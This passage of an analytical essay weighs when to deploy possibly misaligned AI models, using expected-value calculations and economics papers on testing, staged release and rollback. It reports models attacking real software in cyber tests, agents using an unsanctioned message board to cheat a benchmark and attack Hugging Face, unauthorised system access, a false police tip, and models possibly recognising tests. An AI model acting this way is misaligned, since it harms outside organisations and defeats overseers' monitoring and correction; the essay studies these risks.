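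An interview would therefore have been a poor alignment test for Mythos 5, because an aligned model would have given the same answers. The size of the gap between a model's answers and its behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 similar simulated scenarios two to five times with each of eight models. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the models' written reasoning to see why they held back in the other runs.

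| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
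| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mainly because it identified practical obstacles, so it might attack where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may be too low because three-quarters of its runs ended early when it ran out of working memory.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

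GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, could be too high. In 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks nobody is there to be hurt may attack more readily than it would in real use. But Mythos 5 had also described its real target as simulated, often on grounds the researchers judged plainly invalid. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

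The study covers only cybersecurity tasks, so it can't show how often these models would misbehave in other work. It also relies heavily on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. For a developer deciding whether to wait, its most useful result is that a low failure rate has at least two possible explanations, and more runs of the same test won't distinguish between them.

### Testing is also exposure

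Testers have to let a model act to see what it does. In July, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 such cases in 122 attempts by all the agents it tested, and no known harm.

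Other exposures have been accidental. In three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case, 15 real systems installed a software package the model had published.

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent investigators to OpenAI, and one of them reports their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 700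 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Most of the activity came from an internal model, which affected another company even though OpenAI had not released it.

Testing has been harmless in the running case so far. With the 60% test, waiting beats deploying now by 4.8. If a misaligned model would do 48 worth of damage during testing, the expected loss is 0.1 × 48 = 4.8, which cancels that advantage. That damage is less than a tenth of what the same model would do if deployed. With a perfect test, the damage during testing would have to reach 320 to make waiting the worse choice.

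Testers can reduce the exposure by cutting the model off from the outside world. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic found more unintended actions by its models, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. But isolation may make a test less informative. AISI ran its replay study entirely in simulation for safety, which made GPT-6 Astra's results hard to interpret.

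### When the news comes late

A test may produce evidence that nobody notices at the time. AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, but other discoveries took much longer.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. The website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had acted on it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed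 this case, among others, on 9 October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it judged that this and the other cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

An earlier incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such cases, but the search missed the set containing this one. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). By then the finished model had been in use for months. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

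The victims of an intrusion may not notice it either. According to Fortune, none of the organisations affected by the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. At OpenAI, agents in training had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Delay reduces the value of even a good test. Suppose the result of the 60% test might not arrive before period two, forcing the developer to decide without it. Waiting is worth 44.8 if the result arrives in time and 22 if it doesn't. The developer should wait only if the chance of a timely result is at least 79%, because at that chance waiting is worth about 40 (0.79 × 44.8 + 0.21 × 22), the same as not waiting. With a perfect test, the chance would only need to be at least 36%.

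### What the incidents made possible

AISI responds to such worries that testing exists to find dangerous behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Developers acted on what they learned from the incidents of 2026. OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, built a system that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person.

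Companies can learn from incidents they had no part in. A developer might base a 10% estimate of misalignment risk on only ten comparable models. If an eleventh proved misaligned, the developer would hold its own model back, even if another company had built the eleventh.

The reply works better for some incidents than for others. OpenAI learned about its internal model while it could still withhold the model from the public. The news from AISI came after Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, too late to affect that decision but in time to affect later ones. Anthropic also considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. If so, those incidents reveal less about the risk of general release than their severity suggests.

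How much a developer can learn from an incident also depends on finding its cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of that. The investigators had six days on site, mostly studied a single week and could not question the main model. They also used another OpenAI model to read many of the transcripts, and in one case its summary made a plainly malicious act look harmless.

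## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that can't learn everything it needs from tests can limit its exposure by releasing the model in stages, first to its own staff, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. Economists would describe this as a chain of real options, in which each stage gives the developer information and the right to go on to the next.

To value a staged release, the developer works backward from the last stage. For each possible result of the stage before, it works out what it would do at the last stage and what that would be worth. It then uses those values to decide whether the earlier stage is worthwhile.

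### A pilot in the running case

So far, the developer in the running case could deploy its model only to everyone or to no one. Suppose it can run a pilot in period one with a tenth of the users, and that the pilot reveals for certain whether the model is aligned. If it is, the pilot yields 2 instead of 20, and the developer deploys fully in period two for 80. If the model is misaligned, the developer withdraws it. If harm scales with use, a misaligned model does a tenth of the full damage in the pilot, or 50. The pilot is then worth

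0.9 × (2 + 80) − 0.1 × 50 = 68.8,

compared with 40 for full release. Starting small costs an expected 16.2 in early benefits (0.9 × 18) but avoids an expected loss of 45 (0.1 × 450).

The developer avoids that loss only if it actually stops. If it went on to full release whatever the pilot revealed, it would get 0.9 × 82 − 0.1 × 500 = 23.8, which is less than it would get by releasing the model to everyone at the start.

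Harm may not scale with use. A misaligned model might need only one customer's computer to copy itself somewhere out of reach, or to break into a system that many people depend on. If the pilot can cause a fraction k of the full loss, its value is

0.9 × 82 − 0.1 × 500k = 73.8 − 50k.

The pilot is better than full release when k is below about 0.68, but it is better than waiting with perfect learning, which is worth 72, only when k is below about 0.04. Its one advantage over that kind of waiting is the expected 1.8 it earns in period one, and even a small risk of harm cancels this. A developer that could learn for certain whether the model is misaligned without deploying it should therefore almost always do so. Real tests are weaker, however. With the earlier test that catches 60% of misaligned models, waiting is worth 44.8, and the pilot is better when k is below 0.58.

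Published weights don't allow a pilot of this kind, because any recipient could pass them on.

The pilot may also fail to expose a misaligned model. Suppose k is 0.1, but the pilot exposes only a share r of misaligned models, and the developer releases the rest and suffers the full loss. The pilot is then worth 23.8 + 45r, so it must expose at least 36% of misaligned models to beat full release. That could be hard if the fault is rare, since a tenth of the users will encounter it about a tenth as often, and harder still if the model behaves well until it has more access or more users.

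Adding another stage doesn't always help. Suppose the developer could run the 60% test before the pilot, at no cost. After a fail, the probability of misalignment is 40%, and a pilot with k at 0.1 is worth 0.6 × 82 − 0.4 × 50 = 29.2. The developer would run the pilot anyway, so the test is worth nothing. The developer would cancel the pilot after a fail only if k were above about 0.25.

### When time alone brings the news

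The pilot is useful because people learn about the model by using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that using a technology reveals nothing about it, and still concludes that society should adopt AI gradually.

They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The old technology's quality, Qₒ, grows at rate gₒ, and the new technology's quality, Qₙ, grows at a faster rate, gₙ. A sector produces Qₒ if it uses the old technology and αQₙ if it uses the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

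Acemoglu and Lensman call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Society initially puts the probability of a disaster at μ. If one is coming, it arrives at rate λ, after an average of 1/λ years. It then causes damage of δQₙ a year in every sector that uses the new technology. With probability η, a sector that has adopted the technology can't switch back. They give the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it is clear that they harm learning.

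As long as no disaster happens, society becomes more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is Bayes's rule applied continuously. A quiet year is slightly more likely if no disaster is coming, so each one slightly lowers μ, the probability that a disaster is coming. If μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

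Society should use the new technology in a sector when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)],

where ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the extra output the sector gets by using the new technology now. The right side is the expected cost of getting stuck with it. The chance that a disaster strikes in a given year is μλ, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the output of the new one. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate gives the present value of a stream that grows every year.

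If every sector could always switch back, society should adopt the new technology wherever it produced more. If switching back might be impossible, sectors should wait before adopting it. Over time μ falls and the new technology's productivity advantage grows, so every sector eventually adopts it. If sectors differ only in potential damage, those with the least potential damage adopt it first.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should sometimes adopt a technology later if it improves faster. This can happen when the damage from misuse exceeds what the technology produces. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes it worse to be stuck with the technology. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

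The numerical example assumes that the old technology grows at 2% a year and that the discount rate is 4%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that adopt the new technology can't switch back. The initial probability of disaster is set at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so that it also covers lesser harms. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

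Under the adoption condition, these figures imply that the first sector should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because the faster one becomes clearly better than the old technology sooner. But by year 30, the faster technology is adopted in only about 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower one.

The 60 years should not be taken as a forecast. A growth rate of 3.8% is only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, so each unit of net damage is multiplied by 500, compared with about 71 at a growth rate of 2.6%. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend interpreting their conclusions with caution.

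Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Among other remedies, they propose a regulatory sandbox, which would allow the technology in sectors where it can do little harm and ban it elsewhere until a set date. This stages a release by use rather than by number of users.

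In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society would learn about the technology just as fast if no sector adopted it, so gradual adoption does not serve as a pilot. Its benefit is that fewer sectors are stuck with the technology if society learns that it is harmful. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave adoption as a form of experiment to future work.

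### When people learn by using the technology

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that one assumption. A planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after period one equals the share of society that adopted it. Adoption at 30% of full scale gives a 30% chance of finding out, and no adoption gives no chance.

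Suppose, with invented figures, that full adoption yields 1 per period, that harmful AI also causes damage of 4 per period, and that the planner multiplies period-two amounts by 0.9. A planner that expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm, μ, were below 25%. If it can learn and can reverse adoption, full adoption in period one is worth

1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ),

which is positive as long as μ is below about 39%. At 35%, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in period one but to gain about 0.59 in period two, because it will continue only if AI has proved harmless. It should adopt AI everywhere even though it expects a loss at first.

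In general, learning raises the limit from b/d to (1 + v)b / (d + vb), where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage and v is the weight on period two. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the expression in the proof gives a plus.)

If adoption is irreversible, the planner should be more careful, but being able to learn doesn't always mean it should adopt more slowly. With the same figures and a 20% probability of harm, a planner that could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, while one that can learn should start at about 69% of full scale, so that it isn't fully committed if AI turns out to be harmful. At 26%, a planner that could learn nothing would not adopt AI at all, while one that can learn should start at about 47%.

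Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives without adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. In his analysis, the prospect of learning changes adoption in period one as follows:

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

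An optimist here is a planner that would adopt AI even without learning anything more.

The disagreement between Gans and Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore mostly about where evidence comes from. The running case shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer can choose any scale s for its pilot, from 0 to 1, and that harm is proportional to scale. If even the smallest pilot reveals the truth, the pilot is worth 72 − 32s, and the developer should make it as small as it can. If the chance of exposing a misaligned model equals s, as Gans assumes, the value becomes

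22 + 68s − 50s².

The best pilot then includes 68% of users and is worth about 45. A pilot with 10% of users is worth 28.3, less than full release.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model how learning depends on the number of users. The chance of learning rises steeply with the first few users and reaches certainty at some number, possibly far short of everyone. They find that a developer will test on more people than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders and tends to be more optimistic. A tax on harm doesn't fully correct this, since an optimistic developer expects to pay little and a regulator can't observe what the developer believes. They recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the model. Other economists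 have studied adjusting limits on user numbers as evidence comes in.

Both Gans's reversible case and the trials in this model depend on harm ending when use ends. That assumption fits a social media algorithm that makes people miserable until its owner switches it off, but it fits a misaligned frontier model less well because withdrawing the model doesn't undo what it has already done. Gans's planner is willing to adopt AI everywhere to learn about it because the worst result is one bad period. Gans is more cautious outside the model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

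Gans also explains that lab learning can work when the process under study is the same in the lab and in the world. This is roughly true of building materials but less true of AI models, because of evaluation awareness. A pilot avoids part of this problem because its tasks and users are real, though a model might still detect that it is being closely monitored.

### What a pilot is worth to a customer

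Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a company deciding whether to build AI into its operations. The company can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait to see how much AI improves. If it deploys now, it pays a cost it can't recover and gets a system that benefits from only part of the later improvement. If it waits, it can choose a better system but learns nothing about using AI in its own work. A pilot costs money and earns nothing immediately, but it makes the company better at using later AI systems. Tewari shows that a pilot is better than waiting exactly when this added ability raises the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs.

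In one of Tewari's illustrative calculations, the expected quality of AI rises from 1 to 1.8. If a system installed today would capture 20% of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014, and deploying now loses 0.098. If the system would capture 80%, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Tewari finds that faster progress can be a reason to commit later. But the company in Tewari's model waits because today's system would soon be out of date, whereas the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model waits because a more capable technology could do more damage.

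In this model, the most a company can lose from a pilot is what the pilot costs. More uncertainty about future AI therefore never makes a pilot less attractive, since the company gains from good surprises and ignores bad ones. The model leaves out harm to outsiders and catastrophes, and it assumes the company knows in advance how much the pilot will teach it. In the running case, this would be like dropping the 50k. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, also treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay. The model is useful for a company choosing software, but a developer can't use it to decide whether a pilot of a possibly misaligned AI is safe enough to run.

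One of Tewari's practical recommendations does apply to AI developers, which is to decide in advance which pilot results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot. Without such a rule, a pilot can become a permanent expense. The danger is greater for an AI developer, because the pilot in the running example is worth less than immediate release if no result would stop the next stage.

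### Staged releases from GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 at first, and released increasingly large versions over the following months. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delay to general precaution, since OpenAI did not know what would happen if anyone could produce text on demand. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but thezvi considers the concern highly reasonable for its time. A harmless outcome doesn't show that the delay was a mistake, just as the developer in the running case would be right to run pilots even though nine out of ten would find nothing wrong.

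Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. In 2026, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use of a model. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The review went well, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available, but eventually wanted to release models of similar ability. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned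 to test these on a less risky model. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of these restrictions. Later that month, the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public, describing it as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview (Quartz, 2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it did not yet have the safeguards that general release would require and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

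One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards, and limited access to Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before launch, and none found a method that worked in every case.

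Anthropic therefore staged the release of Fable 5 by task, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox. Fortune (2026) reports early data showing that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so most users lost little. Anthropic expected to find after launch that it was blocking some harmless requests, and to correct this as it went. This kind of learning by use carries little risk, because a wrongly blocked request does limited damage and the developer can quickly fix the filter.

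It is harder to say what would have stopped these releases. Anthropic required a satisfactory alignment review before internal use of Mythos Preview, and better safeguards before general release. Neither of the two Glasswing announcements gives a standard by which an outsider could judge whether those safeguards were ready, or names a finding that would have led Anthropic to end the programme or withdraw the model from its partners.

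Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of the trials in their model, which are designed to produce information about risks before wider release. In its account of the project, Anthropic puts more weight on giving defenders a head start. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted important software repaired before then. A stage like this can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing about its model. In the running case, a pilot that revealed nothing would still be better than full release if it gave others time to cut the loss from misalignment from 500 to below 338. Repairing software could help reduce that loss because it makes break-ins harder for misaligned models as well as for people.

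The staged release was a weaker precaution against misalignment itself, because Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data generation while outside access was limited. In its risk report on the model, the company considers how an AI with such access might tamper with its developer's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. It judged the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". If such tampering did happen, restricting the number of outside customers would do little to contain it, so a pilot with few outside customers can still have a high k.

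Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also came out on the same day, so the restricted group could not warn of problems before the general release, even though the two releases shared an underlying model. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in AISI's July exercise. The safeguards on Fable 5 blocked dangerous requests from users, but a model misbehaving during a permitted task is a different problem.

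In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, which included newer models such as Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Restricted access had begun in April as a step towards general release, but it had become a lasting division between what the public and approved specialists can do with the same models.

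## Withdrawing a model after release

A developer that has released its model to everyone may still be able to limit any harm by withdrawing it. Economists use the term "option to abandon" for the right to stop a project that is going badly. The value of this option depends on how likely the developer is to use it in time and how much loss withdrawal would prevent.

### What a rollback is worth

In the running case, full deployment has so far been irreversible. Suppose instead that the developer can try to roll the model back if it proves misaligned. With probability r, the rollback works and limits the loss to 50. Otherwise the loss is 500, as before. Deploying now is then worth

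0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × [50r + 500 × (1 − r)] = 40 + 45r.

Deploying now is worth more than the 72 from waiting with perfect learning only if r, the probability that rollback works, is above about 0.71. If rollback always worked, deploying now would still be worth only 85, because a misaligned model would cause a loss of 50. If the probability of misalignment were above about 29%, waiting would be better even with a perfect rollback.

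If the developer would learn less by waiting, deploying now can be better even when rollback is much less reliable. With the test that catches 60% of misaligned models, a developer that waits will sometimes deploy a misaligned model in period two, which it could also roll back. If it holds back models that fail the test, waiting is worth 44.8 + 18r, so deploying now is better when r is above about 0.18.

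A rollback works only if five conditions hold: somebody notices the problem in time, somebody with the authority to withdraw the model does so, the developer controls every copy, users have a working fallback, and the harm stops when the model stops. If each condition holds 90% of the time, given that the others do, r is only 0.59, and a developer that could learn the truth by waiting should wait. Each would have to hold about 93% of the time for r to reach 0.71.

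*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several steps short of a shutdown, such as blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, filtering outputs and banning high-stakes uses. A developer could cut off most customers but keep an emergency service connected. Because partial measures disrupt fewer people, a developer can justify them on weaker evidence. The paper also recommends arranging fallbacks with customers beforehand and writing contracts that allow the developer to restrict the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies controls on AI models in use, several vendors already have documented procedures for slowing, suspending or ending access.

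It is less clear who would order a withdrawal. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used safety frameworks, laws and other public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier developer governs its internal use of AI agents. They found a named controller with the authority to expand deployment, but none with the authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that companies may have assigned that authority without publishing it, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

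Someone also has to deal with what a withdrawn model leaves behind. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a formal withdrawal process in which an organisation keeps a record of the system's decisions and assigns responsibility for the remaining risk. It warns that without some legal protection for candour, only organisations with little to hide may adopt the process. In the running case, if a successful rollback left a loss of 180 instead of 50, deploying now would be no better than waiting, even if every rollback succeeded.

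### Late detection and the price of a better exit

Suppose a misaligned model does most of its damage in a single event, at an unpredictable time after release. If the event is equally likely on any day and takes M months to arrive on average, the chance of withdrawing the model first is

r = e^(−T/M),

where T is the number of months the developer needs to notice the problem and complete the withdrawal. This assumes that nothing else goes wrong with the rollback. The incidents of 2026 included misbehaviour that went unnoticed for three days, about two months and about seven months. Delays of that length would have these effects:

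| Time until withdrawal | r if M is 12 months | Value of deploying now | r if M is 1 month | Value of deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.99 | 84.6 | 0.91 | 80.8 |
| 2 months | 0.85 | 78.1 | 0.14 | 46.1 |
| 7 months | 0.56 | 65.1 | 0.001 | 40.0 |

Deploying now is better than waiting with perfect learning only if the developer can complete the withdrawal within about four months when M is 12 months, or about ten days when M is one month. AI agents can act much faster than this. Carlucci and colleagues question whether even a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how quickly an agent can act.

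How much a higher r is worth to a developer depends on what it would do otherwise. If it would deploy now in any case, each percentage point of r is worth 0.45, so raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 18. If it can wait and learn the truth, the same increase is worth only 8.5, because waiting is worth 72 and deploying now with r at 0.9 is worth 80.5. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 would be worth nothing to this developer, because it would still wait.

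These figures include everyone's losses. A developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would gain 1.8 instead of 18 from raising r from 0.5 to 0.9. It would also deploy immediately without any means of rollback, because that would be worth 85 to it. Such a developer will probably spend too little on the ability to withdraw its model.

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollback that worked. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was too eager to please and sometimes validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous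 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI controlled every copy of the model and had an earlier version ready, so the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could not take back the advice people had already received.

OpenAI had also tried the update in a small pilot before the launch, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The company trusted the pilot over the testers, which it later described as the wrong call. A larger pilot might not have helped, because the fault made the model more likeable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

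OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. In August 2025 it replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

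*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts about the August removal. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, such as companionship. Other users had built their workflows around it, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of more than 57,000 posts, found complaints about short notice, the pace of retirement and replacements that were not ready.

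GPT-5 was technically a working fallback, but many users did not accept it. The case shows how much pressure a developer could face if it withdrew a popular model on uncertain evidence. It does not show that OpenAI would have restored a model it believed to be dangerous, since the company had removed GPT-4o in an ordinary product change.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to shut off the oldest version that outside developers could still use. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes one supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights. Users could then keep the model for as long as they liked, and OpenAI could never withdraw it again.

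A developer can instead keep a retired model's weights itself. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep all of them running, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without committing to do the same for other models (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). A developer that wants an old model as an emergency fallback therefore needs both a stored copy and enough computing capacity to bring the model back quickly.

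### Weights that nobody can recall

If a developer publishes a model's weights, r is close to zero, and deploying now in the running case is worth 40 again. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their proposal on the grounds that restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Publication lets users keep a model they rely on, which GPT-4o's users could not do, but it also lets people who misuse the model keep it.

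Organisations that use a published model can still stop using it. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

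According to the chairmen's foreword to the report, replacing a downloaded AI model in products built on it "can take months of work". The foreword also describes removals that take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but those figures are for foreign technology that has become deeply embedded, with Huawei and ZTE as the main example. In news coverage of the report, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) applies them to removing the AI models.

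The chairmen want American companies to use American models, so they have a reason to emphasise the difficulty. But their explanation is convincing. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, whose buyers may not know where the model came from. Finding all those products is much harder than finding a radio on a tower.

Months may be too long if the model is misaligned. In the example above, if the harm takes a month to arrive on average, a two-month withdrawal finishes before it arrives only 14% of the time. Removal by law-abiding companies also doesn't stop attackers, who can strip a published model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

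### Cheap patches and costly pivots

When developers find a fault in a model, they usually change the model instead of withdrawing it. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) treats such changes as real options to explain why AI companies tend to move between quiet periods, small updates and occasional major releases.

In Buhai's model, a company privately observes the technical or reputational state of its product, z, which changes partly at random. It can issue a patch, such as a minor retraining or a new safeguard, at a cost of K₁. It can also make a pivot, such as switching to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. Either one moves z immediately to a new level. Because each change has a fixed cost, the company does not respond to every small movement in z. It does nothing while z stays within a certain range, patches when z falls to the bottom of the range, and pivots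 when z reaches the top. At the bottom, the company is indifferent between carrying on and patching:

V(β₁) = V(z₁*) − K₁,

where V is the company's value, β₁ is the bottom of the range and z₁* is the level of z just after a patch. A similar equation holds for a pivot.

The company also decides how often to publish results on performance and safety. Buhai finds that, if controlling the timing of publication is cheap enough, the company will announce short periods of silence around the points where it would patch or pivot. This prevents new results from causing sudden swings in public opinion when the company is about to act.

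This leads to four predictions. Disclosures should become rarer and more alike just before a major release and then arrive in a burst. Patches should be more frequent after a major release than before it. Published performance should cluster around two levels, one after patches and one after major releases. A company's debt should affect the timing of pivots but not the timing of easily reversed patches. Buhai specifies how to test these predictions with release notes and published evaluations but leaves data collection to later work.

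The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a patch in Buhai's sense, and OpenAI reversed it in about a day. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was closer to a pivot. If the first prediction is right, outsiders will learn least about a company's models just before the changes that are hardest to undo. In Buhai's model this does little damage, because the silences are short and public, and because only gains to the company and its customers count. The lack of information is more worrying if an AI model might harm other people, who would have less chance of spotting a problem before the change.

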